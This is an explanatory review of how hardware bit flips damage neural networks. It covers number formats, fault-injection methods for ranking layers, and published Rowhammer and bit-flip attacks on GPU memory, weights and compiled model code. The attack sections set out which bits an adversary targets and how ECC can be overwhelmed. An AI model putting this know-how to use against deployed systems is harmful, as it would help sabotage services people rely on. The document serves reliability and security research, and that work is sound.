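# Finding the parameters and layers of a neural network that hardware faults damage most

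## Why a few bits matter more than the rest

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay the same while the network is in use. A computer stores each weight as bits, and hardware can corrupt a bit when a particle strikes a chip, a memory cell wears out, or a circuit runs at too low a voltage. These errors are called faults, and the most important one here is the bit flip, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or a 1 becomes a 0. Often a bit flip goes undetected and the network keeps returning answers, some of them now wrong. Engineers call this silent data corruption.

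Most bit flips do no visible harm to a network, but a few ruin it. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) measured this difference on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 100 random bits lowered its accuracy by less than 1%, while flipping 13 chosen bits lowered it from 69.8% to 0.1%, the accuracy expected from guessing among the test's thousand categories. Anyone testing a network for unreliable hardware, or deciding which parts to protect, therefore needs to find these damaging positions, or at least the parts of the network that contain them.

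### Weights, activations, loss and gradient

A network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. The network uses the same weights for every input but computes new activations each time. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, a layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and the output of each filter is called a channel.

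The loss is a single number for how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples; training works by lowering it. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one weight changes, and a single backward pass through the network yields it for every weight at once. For a small change in a weight,

change in loss ≈ gradient × change in weight.

If the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight is −0.2 and a fault changes the weight by −0.1, the loss rises by about 0.02, the product of the two. A change of +0.1 would have lowered the loss instead. The damage from a bit flip therefore depends on the size and direction of the change and on how strongly the loss responds to that weight. This estimate is accurate only for small changes, and some flips change a weight by a factor of thousands. That is one reason many researchers run the damaged network instead of relying on the gradient.

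### What a flip does to a stored number

How far a bit flip moves a weight depends on the number format. The simplest format is fixed-point, in which the binary point stays in one place. Qm.n denotes a fixed-point number with m integer bits and n fractional bits. In Q2.6, using the standard signed encoding (two's complement), the eight bits are worth −2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/64. A weight of 0.5 has a 1 only in the 1/2 place, so flipping its top bit changes it to −2 + 0.5 = −1.5. In Q3.13 the top bit is worth −4, so the same flip gives −3.5.

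That spare integer bit makes a network less tolerant of faults. In *Ares*, Reagen, Gupta and colleagues (2018) used fault injection, which means they deliberately flipped bits in copies of six networks, ran the copies and measured the errors. One small digit classifier needed only Q2.6 to keep its accuracy, and in that format it tolerated a bit error rate (the probability that any given bit flips) ten times higher than in Q3.13. Q3.13 has one more integer bit and seven more fractional bits. The extra integer bit gave the weights a range they did not need, so a flip there could push a weight far outside its normal values. The extra fractional bits mattered much less, because flipping one changes the value very little.

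Quantisation stores weights as low-precision numbers, often 8-bit integers that share one scale. Rakin and colleagues gave each layer its own scale. In the closely similar scheme that Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, applied to language models, the scale is the largest absolute weight in a block of weights divided by 127, and

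weight = scale × (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀),

where each b is a bit. With a scale of 0.01, the integer 50 stands for 0.5. Its bits are 00110010. Flip the sign bit b₇ and the integer becomes −128 + 50 = −78, so the weight becomes −0.78. No single flip in the block can do more than this: the sign bit moves a weight by 128 scale steps, barely more than the size of the largest weight already there. It follows that one unusually large weight raises the stakes for all its neighbours, because it stretches the scale, and every flip is a multiple of the scale.

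Flipping the top exponent bit of a floating-point weight can make the weight thousands of times larger. A 16-bit float (FP16) has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits. The mantissa holds the number's digits, and the exponent sets the power of two that multiplies them. The format stores the exponent with 15 added, so 0.5, which is 2⁻¹, has a stored exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the top bit changes this to 11110, or 30, so the actual exponent becomes 30 − 15 = 15 and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768. For a typical weight between −1 and 1, the flip multiplies the value by 65,536. If the weight is exactly 1, the stored exponent becomes 11111, which the format reserves for infinity and for results that are not numbers (NaN). The 32-bit float and the 16-bit bfloat16, two other common formats, have eight exponent bits, so the same flip multiplies a typical weight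 by 2¹²⁸.

| Format | Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-point Q2.6 | top bit | −1.5 |
| Fixed-point Q3.13 | top bit | −3.5 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | lowest bit | 0.51 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.01 | sign bit | −0.78 |
| FP16 | lowest mantissa bit | about 0.5005 |
| FP16 | sign bit | −0.5 |
| FP16 | second-highest exponent bit | about 0.002 |
| FP16 | top exponent bit | 32,768 |
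| bfloat16 | top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) confirmed this arithmetic on real networks in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipping bits one at a time in 19 image classifiers with 32-bit float weights. They called a flip damaging if it reduced the network's accuracy by more than a tenth. In the five models for which they counted flips by direction, all of the more than 1.5 million damaging flips turned a 0 into a 1. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 only shrinks the weight, and losing one weight usually does a network little harm. In most of the models, roughly half the weights had at least one damaging bit, nearly always the top exponent bit.

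The rest of the network determines whether the enormous value spreads. ReLU turns a huge negative activation into zero, which stops the damage. When Hong and colleagues replaced ReLU in a small digit classifier with a function that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50% to 99%.

In a float network, the dangerous bits are at the top of the exponent in almost any weight. They are still a small minority of all bits. For VGG16, a large image classifier, Hong and colleagues estimated that flipping one bit at random has about a 1.3% chance of doing serious damage. Quantisation removes these easy targets. In their digit classifiers, it cut the share of vulnerable weights from about 50% to between 1% and 2%. Rakin and colleagues found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly picked float weight was enough to break ResNet-18. The 8-bit version withstood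 100 random flips but failed after 13 chosen ones. When every flip changes a weight only modestly, the damage depends mostly on which weights are hit, and the number format doesn't reveal which weights matter most.

Flipping the sign bit of a typical floating-point weight changes its value by less than two, which Hong and colleagues judged too little to cause severe damage. But Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv's *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) describes severe failures in image classifiers, object detectors and language models after flips of a few well-chosen sign bits. The two results are compatible because Hong's team flipped one bit at a time, while the later attack combines several flips.

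### Where a hotspot can sit

A hotspot is a bit, weight, channel or layer where a fault does far more damage than elsewhere in the same network. The sensitivity of a location is the damage that a given fault does there. People look for hotspots at several levels, partly because different levels suit different practical needs and partly because testing at finer levels takes more computing time. ResNet-18 has 93 million bits and about twenty layers, so testing every layer is feasible, but testing every bit may not be. Hong and colleagues estimated that flipping every bit of VGG16 in turn would have taken their computing cluster about 942 days.

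Sensitivity to faults is uneven at every level researchers have examined. In *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, a survey of protective designs, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) write that in most networks only a fraction of the neurons (the units that each produce one activation) cause severe errors when their computation goes wrong. They also describe a training method that rescales weights until the channels of a layer are about equally sensitive, which is useful only if the channels start out unequal. Layers can also differ greatly. Reagen and colleagues found that the most robust layers of one image classifier tolerated a bit error rate up to 2,781 times higher than the most fragile.

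In the two largest image classifiers that Reagen and colleagues tested, activations withstood up to 50 times more faults than weights did. They attribute this to the reuse of weights. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in the image, so one bad weight corrupts the whole channel, while one bad activation affects only a few later sums.

Faults also damage some parts of a language model more than others. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports tests that injected 5,000 faults per model, targeting the processor's instructions rather than stored weights. The output head, which turns the last activations into a score for each possible next word, was among the most vulnerable components. The LayerNorm steps, which rescale activations between layers, were the least vulnerable.

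A layer's rank doesn't show how sensitivity is distributed among its weights. A layer may score badly because all its weights are moderately sensitive or because a few are extremely sensitive, and those two cases call for different protection. A layer may also look fragile only because it is large, since at the same bit error rate, a layer with ten times as many weights receives ten times as many flips.

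### Chance faults and chosen faults

Two groups of researchers work on this problem, and they often assess the same network in opposite ways. One group, reliability engineers, studies faults that happen by chance in cars, aircraft and data centres. Some of them also hope to save energy by running memory at a lower voltage. This might be safe for some neural networks, which survive fault rates near 10⁻⁴, whereas ordinary computing needs rates of around 10⁻¹⁵, as Reagen and colleagues point out. For these purposes, the useful measure is the average effect of many random faults.

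Security researchers study an adversary who can choose which bits in memory to corrupt. Hong and colleagues complain that tests with random errors give a defender little information about such an attack. They cite an experiment in which random errors in 2,600 of a network's 2.5 million weights reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. An attacker is interested in the worst damage that the fewest flips can do, rather than this average. In ResNet-18, a random draw of 100 bits from 93 million has roughly one chance in 70,000 of including even one of the 13 that Rakin's team chose. Other sets of bits would probably do as much harm, but a tester who samples only at random could go a long time without finding one.

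The reliability and security literatures are largely separate. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2023), a review by reliability engineers of 220 papers, excludes adversarial attacks as "belonging to the security scenario". It also excludes studies of faults affecting only weights in memory that error-correcting codes usually protect. These codes store extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair some flips. Bit-flip attacks target weights in memory, and Rakin and colleagues regard error-correcting codes as a defence that a determined attacker can break. A ranking of the most vulnerable parts from one literature may therefore be a poor guide for the other, even when both concern the same model.

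### Static, dynamic and hybrid

Authors use "static" and "dynamic" to describe different things, sometimes the fault itself. Reagen and colleagues call a fault static if it persists, as in a weak memory cell, and transient if it comes and goes. *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies* (Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) uses "permanent" for lasting faults. The standard model of a permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, a bit that always reads as 0 or always as 1. A bit flip lasts only until something writes a new value to the cell. The difference matters less for weights, because a running network reads its weights but never rewrites them, so a flipped weight stays wrong until someone reloads the model. A stuck bit has no effect if the bit already had that value.

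"Static" and "dynamic" can also describe when faults are injected. In Ares, the software that Reagen and colleagues built, static injection edits the saved weights before the network runs, while dynamic injection changes values during the run. Only dynamic injection can change activations, because they do not exist until the network receives an input.

Below, "dynamic" and "static" describe how a ranking of parameters or layers is obtained. A dynamic ranking comes from running faulted copies of the network, while a static ranking is calculated from the healthy network without running any faulted copy. The same words can also describe faults and how they are injected, so both may apply to a single experiment. Reagen's team wrote persistent faults into saved weights and then ran the network to compare its layers, so the faults and the injection were static but the ranking was dynamic.

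Ahmadilivani, Taheri and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Hardware Reliability Assessment Methods*, sort the methods in much the same way but call the groups fault injection, analytical and hybrid. Wang and colleagues instead separate data-free methods, which need no real examples, from data-based methods, which do. Under the definitions used here, a score from gradients alone is static, because the network is intact when it runs. One could also reasonably call all data-based methods dynamic, since the network has to run on examples before anyone can compute a gradient. The method of *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* is static under either definition, as it needs only the stored weights.

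A hybrid search uses a static score to pick candidate bits, then tests them on a copy of the network. Rakin and colleagues rank the bits of each layer by gradient, flip the best candidate in one layer, record the loss, and restore the bit before moving on to the next layer. They keep the flip that raised the loss most, then repeat the search on the damaged network. *DeepHammer* (2020) uses the same kind of search but chooses only bits that the attacker's hardware can flip.

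## Deciding which faults and which damage to rank by

Two careful testers can rank the layers of the same network in opposite orders because they assumed different faults or measured different kinds of damage. Before testing, anyone making a ranking has to decide whether the faults are random or deliberate, how many occur at once, how long they last, what they affect and what counts as damage.

### Chance faults or chosen faults

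In a hypothetical network with two layers, layer A has 10 million bits, and one in a million is harmful, meaning that flipping it alone ruins the network. Layer B has 10,000 bits, and one in 10,000 is harmful.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful bits | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that a random flip in this layer does harm | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Share of the network's harmful bits | 91% | 9% |
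| Harmful bits left after protecting this whole layer | 1 | 10 |

A flip in B is 100 times as likely to be harmful as a flip in A. But if every bit is equally likely to flip, A receives 1,000 times as many flips as B, so harmful flips occur ten times as often in A. An engineer predicting where the next failure will probably come from should therefore rank A first, but one who can protect only 10,000 bits should rank B first. Protecting all of B removes one eleventh of the risk, while protecting 10,000 randomly chosen bits of A removes about 1/1,100 of it.

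Neither average matters to an attacker who can choose which bit to flip, because one harmful bit is enough and both layers have one. Protecting B alone barely hinders this attacker, and protecting all of A still leaves a harmful bit in B. The defender needs to know where the harmful bits are, or how few flips it takes to ruin the network, and a ranking of layers provides neither.

### How often such faults happen

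Chance faults are rare on one chip but can be frequent across thousands. Reliability engineers measure their rate in FIT (failures in time), the number of failures in a billion hours of operation. Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Thales*, assumed a rate of 600 FIT per megabyte for flip-flops, the small cells that hold values inside a processor. At that rate, a processor with one megabyte of flip-flops would have a fault about once every 190 years, and 10,000 such processors would together have about one a week.

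That rate is an assumption, but some operators have published what they saw on working machines. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that Google finds a few processor cores that silently miscalculate per several thousand machines. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) listed 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that run most large networks). It attributed six of them to silent data corruption, though Meta could count only the corruption that someone noticed. Neither source shows which layers the faults hit, so neither can replace testing.

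The evidence for chosen faults comes from Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which accessing some cells very frequently can flip bits in neighbouring cells. Researchers had known of it in ordinary computer memory for more than a decade when Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, first demonstrated it on a separate graphics card. They used an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and switched off its error-correcting code (ECC). They found eight bits that flipped across four banks, which are sections of the memory. They found none on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU or on an A100, a data-centre GPU that uses a different type of memory, HBM.

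Lin and colleagues tested four of the eight flips on five image classifiers with FP16 weights. For each flip and model, they made 50 attempts, each with a different weight in the vulnerable position, and reported the worst result. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, and each reduced the accuracy of all five classifiers to 0.12% or less. The other two hit the mantissa and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, as the FP16 format would suggest. For one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to find an average loss across the models of more than 99% of the original accuracy. Nearly any weight would do, so this attacker had little need to rank them.

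Later demonstrations produced many more flips, although several targeted page tables instead, the records that determine which part of memory each program can reach. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes one such attack, and GDDRHammer and GeForge are two others. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that most of the 25 GDDR6 cards tested were vulnerable, but that cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory were not. GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX 6000, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

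The largest increase in flips per gigabyte came with *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026). It reports 114,488 on the A6000 and lists earlier results for that card of 16 for GPUHammer, 45 for GPUBreach and 758 for GDDRHammer. Across four GDDR6 cards with ECC off, it reports between about 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte. At the A6000 rate, roughly one bit in 75,000 can flip. If those bits were evenly spread, a copy of 8-bit ResNet-18, with its 93 million bits of weights, would contain about 1,240 of them. At the GPUHammer rate, it would usually contain none. With more than a thousand bits to choose from, an attacker has reason to search for the most damaging ones.

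ECC changes which faults reach the network. On these cards it corrects one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detects two. Switching it on stopped GPUHammer and GPUBreach, according to a security notice from OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research. Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, and they cite a 6.5% loss of usable memory.

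GPUThor, however, sometimes flips two or three bits in the same block. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues recorded 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in four banks of their A6000. The uncorrectable errors came about once an hour during the attack, and each one stopped every program on the GPU until someone reset it. In the silent case, three flips produced the same check pattern as a single flip elsewhere, so the hardware wrongly flipped a fourth, healthy bit to correct the error. A network stored there would then have four wrong bits within 32 bytes, enough space for sixteen FP16 weights. This happened only once, but it suggests that someone testing a model for ECC memory should flip several neighbouring bits together as well as one at a time.

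These results cover a limited set of machines. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 cards they tested, and many of the largest models run on server GPUs that use HBM. An attacker also has to run programs on the victim's GPU. GPUHammer's attack on another user's weights fails if the GPU's memory is partitioned so that users never share a bank.

### One flip or a bit error rate

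Testing one flip at a time makes the cause of any damage obvious, but testing at a bit error rate is closer to what happens in memory running at too low a voltage. When flips are sparse, the two tests are closely related. At a bit error rate of one in a million, the chance that at least one harmful bit flips is about 1 in 100,000 for layer A and 1 in a million for layer B, because layer A has ten times as many harmful bits.

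At a bit error rate of 1%, the same calculation gives about 9.6% for A and 1% for B. But A now has around 100,000 flipped bits, nearly all of which would have appeared harmless in a single-flip test. Their small effects can add up or reinforce one another, as they do in attacks that flip several sign bits together. A ranking made from single flips is therefore a reasonable guide to rare, isolated faults but a poor one to dense faults. It also can't identify the combinations of flips that a patient attacker might look for.

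### Persistent or passing faults

A bit flip in a stored weight persists, but a passing fault in a processor corrupts only the calculations that use the affected value before a new one replaces it. If a flip-flop holds a weight for four multiplications before receiving the next weight, a bit flip there corrupts at most four outputs, whereas editing the stored weight corrupts every output that depends on it. Tyagi and colleagues warn that tools that imitate processor faults by editing weights and activations can therefore misestimate the damage.

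They also object to how those tools average their results. Ares and two similar tools, PyTorchFI and TensorFI, inject faults into the network's values as if each value were equally likely to suffer one. Tyagi and colleagues instead weight each result by its probability:

expected accuracy after a fault = p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + p₃A₃ + …

where p is the probability that the fault hits a given place, and A is the network's accuracy if it does. The probabilities add up to 1, because the formula assumes that a fault has occurred.

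Suppose a fault in an early layer reduces accuracy to 50% and a fault in the last layer reduces it to 70%. The expected accuracy after a fault is 60% if the two layers are equally likely to be hit, but (100 × 50 + 70) / 101, or 50.2%, if the early layer is 100 times as likely to be hit. Tyagi and colleagues found a similar difference when they simulated two small networks on NVDLA, a chip design for running neural networks. Values in the last layer were about a hundred times less likely to receive a fault than those in earlier layers. Slow layers keep their values in the hardware for longer, so a transient fault has more time to hit them. The team concluded that transient faults reduce accuracy far more than estimated by tools that assume equal probabilities.

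A ranking for passing faults therefore depends on the network, the chip and how the chip schedules the work, so moving the same model to another accelerator could change the order. Tyagi and colleagues also assumed that ECC or similar checks protect the main memory, and they considered only single bit flips inside the processor. Their probabilities don't apply to a Rowhammer attack, which targets the main memory.

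Their formula leaves out how often faults occur. A fault might greatly reduce a network's accuracy but almost never happen on the chip that runs it. To estimate how much accuracy the network will lose in use, an engineer has to combine the accuracy after a fault with the fault rate.

### Weights, activations or the program

Weights receive most of the attention, but activations matter more for transient faults. The output of one layer is numerically the same as the input to the next, but an accelerator may hold them in different flip-flops with different chances of a fault, so one value can be two targets. Other flip-flops control the order of operations and the addresses of data, and a fault in one of them usually crashes the accelerator.

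The program that runs the network can also have hotspots. A framework such as PyTorch normally reads a description of the network and calls general-purpose routines to carry it out. A deep-learning compiler instead turns the network into machine code for one type of processor, writing the network's layers and connections into the instructions. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied 16 programs from two such compilers, TVM and Glow. Fourteen classified images, one recognised handwritten digits with a much smaller network, and one generated images.

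A bit of program code counted as vulnerable if flipping it alone reduced a classifier to guessing or severely changed the generator's images. Between 0.52% and 7.54% of the code bits were vulnerable, with a weighted average of 2.00%, or nearly 16,600 bits per program. A flipped bit can change an instruction's operation or the data it works on, so it can disrupt the calculation for almost every input.

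The results also include a real example of the problem with layers A and B. Chen and colleagues compiled three of the classifiers with and without quantisation. Quantising lowered the share of vulnerable code bits in all three, and in two of them it also lowered the number. In ResNet50, the share fell from 2.59% to 2.17%, which made a random flip in the code less likely to do damage. But the quantised network needed more than twice as much code, so the number of vulnerable bits nearly doubled, from 8,091 to 15,846, giving an attacker more bits to target.

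Ranking layers would help little with these programs, since the vulnerable bits were spread fairly evenly through the code. In one ResNet50 program, the operation with the most vulnerable bits held only 13% of them. Keeping the weights secret isn't a sufficient defence either. When Chen and colleagues trained the same structure on different data, about half the vulnerable bits were in the same places. They also attacked ordinary computer memory without using the victim's weights. Across nine programs, an average of 1.4 bit flips reduced accuracy to about the level of guessing, and no program crashed.

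Ranking weights does not examine the bits in a compiled model's code, so anyone protecting the model has to treat the code as a separate target. The ordinary ResNet50 programs that TVM produced each had only about 39 kilobytes of code, so regularly comparing the code with a clean copy should take little computation.

### What counts as damage

People usually measure damage to a classifier by its loss of accuracy, either in percentage points or as a fraction of its original accuracy. In the GPUHammer tests, one bit flip reduced AlexNet's accuracy from 56.66% to 0.10% and ResNet50's from 80.26% to 0.08%. AlexNet lost about 57 percentage points and ResNet50 about 80, but both lost more than 99% of their original accuracy. Measuring in percentage points makes AlexNet look sturdier, though both networks were useless afterwards. Within one network, both measures rank the layers in the same order,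 because the original accuracy is the same whichever layer the fault hits.

The threshold for harm affects the ranking. Hong's team counted a bit as vulnerable if flipping it caused a loss of a tenth of the accuracy, while Chen and colleagues required accuracy to fall to the level of random guessing. A layer with many moderately harmful bits could rank first under Hong's threshold and last under Chen's. The two teams' counts of vulnerable bits are not directly comparable, both because the thresholds differ and because Hong's team studied weights while Chen's studied code. The GPUHammer scores differ too, because they are the worst results from 50 attempts and give little information about the average attempt.

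A language model produces text rather than a choice among fixed categories, so testers often use perplexity. It comes from the probability p that the model gave to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word):

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p).

If a fault halves the probability of every correct token, perplexity doubles, yet the model may still rank the same tokens highest and produce the same text. A fault can also change the text while barely raising perplexity. Suppose it affects one token in a thousand, lowering that token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001. The average of −ln p rises by ln(500) / 1000, about 0.006, so perplexity increases by only 0.6%. If that token is a digit in a dose or a bank transfer, the error could be serious.

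A stricter test gives the healthy and faulted models the same prompt, with random sampling switched off, and counts any changed token as damage. This catches a wrong digit, but it also counts "large" in place of "big" as damage. The test is suited to checking whether hardware reproduces results exactly. Scoring the answers on a task is better for checking whether they are still right, though accuracy can miss changes in a model's safety behaviour, such as whether it still refuses dangerous requests.

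Crashes need a separate count. A crash is visible, so it may be better than a silent wrong answer for a system that can restart safely, but it may be worse for one that must respond at once. Leaving crashed runs out of the average makes a fragile layer look safe. Suppose a tester injects 100 faults into one layer of a network with 70% accuracy, and 30 runs crash while the other 70 still reach 70% accuracy. The average over the surviving runs is 70%, the same as without faults. Counting each crash as zero accuracy lowers the average to 49%.

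## Measuring each layer by injecting faults

The most direct way to rank layers dynamically is to inject faults into one layer at a time and measure how much worse the network's answers get. Reagen and colleagues described a procedure for this in 2018 with their Ares software, and developers of newer tools still check their results against it.

### The Ares procedure

To rank layers by the sensitivity of their weights, a tester works through these steps:

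1. Run the healthy network on its test set in floating point and record the percentage of wrong answers. This is the baseline error.
2. Convert the network to fixed-point numbers, using the fewest bits that leave the error unchanged.
3. Choose a layer and a bit error rate. Flip each bit of that layer's weights with that probability and leave the other layers alone.
4. Run the test set on the damaged copy and record the error. Do this many times with newly drawn flips and take the average.
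5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at other rates to draw a curve of error against bit error rate.
6. Read four numbers off the curve: the highest rate at which the error does not rise at all, and the highest rates at which it rises by no more than 1%, 5% and 10%.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other layers. The layer with the lowest tolerable rate is the most fragile.

Pyne, Pentecost and colleagues make clear in *Quantifying the impact of data encoding on DNN fault tolerance* that the percentages in step 6 are relative to the baseline error. A network with a baseline error of 1.68% reaches the 10% mark at an error of about 1.85%, which is only 17 more mistakes in 10,000 images. A network with a baseline error of 35% reaches it at 38.5%. The same mark therefore allows far more damage in a network with a high baseline error. This doesn't affect the order of layers within one network, because they all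 share a baseline.

Weight faults don't add to the running time, because Ares writes them into the saved copy beforehand. Ares has to add activation faults to the network's own calculations, using the same kind of array operations as the network. A GPU performs these quickly, and the slowdown stayed below 3.5 times. Reagen and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 488 times for general tools that insert faults into a running program, which would make a sweep over many rates, layers and fault patterns impractical.

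### Results for six networks

Reagen's team tested five image classifiers and TiGRU, a network that recognises spoken digits. TiGRU is recurrent, meaning it processes a recording in steps and carries a set of values, called the hidden state, from one step to the next.

| Network | Task | Layers | Weights | Baseline error | Smallest weight format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNetFC | handwritten digits | 3 | 270,000 | 1.68% | Q2.6 |
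| LeNetCNN | handwritten digits | 4 | 600,000 | 0.9% | Q2.8 |
| CF-VGG | small photographs, 10 categories | 12 | 7.9 million | 10.17% | Q2.10 |
| VGG16 | photographs, 1,000 categories | 16 | 135 million | 35% | Q2.10 |
| ResNet50 | photographs, 1,000 categories | 54 | 25 million | 31% | Q3.13 |
| TiGRU | spoken digits | 3 | 10 million | 3.6% | Q2.12 |

All the curves had a similar shape. The error barely changed at low fault rates, then rose gradually, then rose sharply beyond a point called the knee. The knee usually came at a rate orders of magnitude higher than the highest rate that did not increase the error.

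With every network in Q3.13, the highest bit-flip rate without any loss ranged from 4 × 10⁻⁹ for VGG16 to 6 × 10⁻⁶ for LeNetCNN. Most of this 1,500-fold difference comes from the sizes of the networks. VGG16 has about 2.2 billion bits of weights in this format, so its limit is roughly nine flips, while LeNetCNN has 9.6 million bits and a limit of about 58 flips. LeNetCNN therefore tolerates about seven times as many flips as VGG16.

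Size explains much less of the difference between layers. The widest gap within one network was 2,781 times, between a block of convolutional layers in CF-VGG and its first fully connected layer (where every unit receives every output of the previous layer). CF-VGG's convolutional layers together have about 28 times as many weights as its fully connected layers. Size can therefore account for only about a hundredth of the gap, unless the first fully connected layer holds only a small part of the fully connected layers' weights.

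For the deepest networks, Reagen and colleagues grouped similar neighbouring layers into blocks and tested each block. This saves time and makes the charts easier to read, but it can hide one fragile layer among sturdy ones. Someone who wants to protect individual layers of ResNet50 would have to test the layers in the most fragile blocks individually.

The slope of the curve matters as well as its starting point. Suppose layer A starts to lose accuracy at a fault rate of 10⁻⁷ but reaches a 10% loss only at 10⁻⁵, while layer B starts at 10⁻⁶ and reaches a 10% loss at 2 × 10⁻⁶. Layer A is more fragile if the application can't accept any loss, but layer B is more fragile if it can accept 10%. Among the networks that Reagen's team tested, the blocks of VGG16 lost accuracy most gradually and those of ResNet50 most abruptly. An engineer who runs memory close to its limit has less room for error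 with ResNet50, because a few more faults can sharply reduce its accuracy.

### Why activations tolerate more faults

Reagen and colleagues found that activations tolerated up to 50 times more faults than weights, and they attributed this to the reuse of weights. VGG16's second convolutional layer applies each weight at 224 × 224 positions, so one faulty weight affects about 50,000 sums. One faulty input activation affects at most 576, because each of the 64 filters covers it in nine positions. In a fully connected layer, however, a faulty weight affects only one sum per image, while a faulty activation affects one sum in every unit. The explanation therefore holds for convolutional layers but not for fully connected ones.

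A later experiment supports this. In *MRFI*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023) flipped single bits in the first layer of VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, and tested the network on 10,000 images. Flips in activations left its accuracy at 76.49%, while flips in weights lowered it slightly, to 76.34%. Both kinds of flip changed nearly all the activations in the last layers, but most of those changes were too small to alter the answer, so the number of values a fault changes is a poor measure of harm.

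### Checking Ares against a chip

Reagen and colleagues compared Ares with a real neural network chip. They lowered the voltage of the chip's weight memory in steps, which made bits fail, and used counters on the chip to measure the bit error rate at each step. Then they simulated the same error rates in Ares. The classification errors Ares predicted differed from those measured on the chip by 12% on average.

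This supports an important assumption, that bit flips occur at random and are equally likely in every bit. The assumption could have failed, because real memory has weak cells in particular places. But the test covered only one chip and one small digit classifier with three fully connected layers. The faults hit the weights of all the layers at once, so the test measured the total damage and not how the layers rank by vulnerability. It also didn't include a convolutional layer, the type in which most of the later studies found their hotspots.

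### What an average curve can hide

At a bit error rate of 10⁻³, 100 fault patterns in LeNetCNN gave a mean error of 12.2% and a median of 6.8%. Most patterns did modest damage, but a few did enough to raise the mean to nearly twice the median. For example, 90 patterns with an error of 6.8% and ten with about 61% would give the same mean. In the outliers, the network sometimes kept misreading one digit and sometimes misread about half of the digits but got the rest right. The second kind of failure raised the error more.

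Two layers can therefore have the same mean even if one always loses a little accuracy and the other usually loses none but occasionally fails completely. For a camera that identifies products in a shop, the mean may be all that matters. For a car, the tester should also report the worst few per cent of fault patterns. Ares reads its 1%, 5% and 10% marks off the average curve, so they don't show these patterns.

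Very small layers cause a different problem, because they get few flips. The last layer of LeNetFC has only 1,000 weights, or 8,000 bits in Q2.6, and its curve rises in steps because flips come in whole numbers. At an error rate of one in a million, 150 fault patterns would contain about one flip in total, so a flat curve at that rate shows mainly that the layer was rarely hit. Large layers have the opposite disadvantage, since they get more flips at the same error rate.

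Injecting about the same number of faults into every layer ranks layers by damage per fault, without accounting for how many faults each layer receives in practice. Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, injecting stuck-at faults one at a time into 32-bit float weights. In a four-layer digit classifier, they tested between about 9,000 and 9,600 faults per layer, although the largest layer had more than 1,300 times as many weights as the smallest. They counted a fault as unsafe if it changed the network's answer or moved its confidence by more than 5%. The share of unsafe faults was about 50% higher in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones.

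The same test on Tiny YOLO, which finds objects in photographs, gave a different pattern, in which only the first convolutional layer stood out. The result also depended on the picture. With one photograph of several horses, unsafe faults in the first layer rose by 10%, and in one example the faulty network found a single sheep instead of the horses. Ruospo and colleagues used only seven photographs for Tiny YOLO and 37 images for the digit classifier so that they could inject more faults. Seven photographs are too few to establish how the layers rank in general, especially when the results for one were so different.

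### How training and number formats change the ranking

Even when measured with many images and fault patterns, a curve applies to only one trained copy of a network. Pyne and colleagues trained a 12-layer image classifier 20 times with the same data and settings, changing only the random starting point. The bit error rates at which the classification error rose by 0.5% or 1% differed by up to a factor of four between copies, and those for a 5% rise differed by up to a factor of 4.5. The rates for a 10% rise, close to the knee, differed less.

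They tested whole networks, so their results don't show how much the order of layers changes. A gap of 2,781 times would probably survive retraining, but a gap of two or three times might not. The 2,781 figure comes from the zero-loss point, which is more sensitive than the 10% mark to small differences between copies. The agreement near the knee is a reason to compare layers at the 10% mark too. Pyne and colleagues advise testing again after each retraining, and Ruospo and colleagues warn that any small change to the weights could alter the result.

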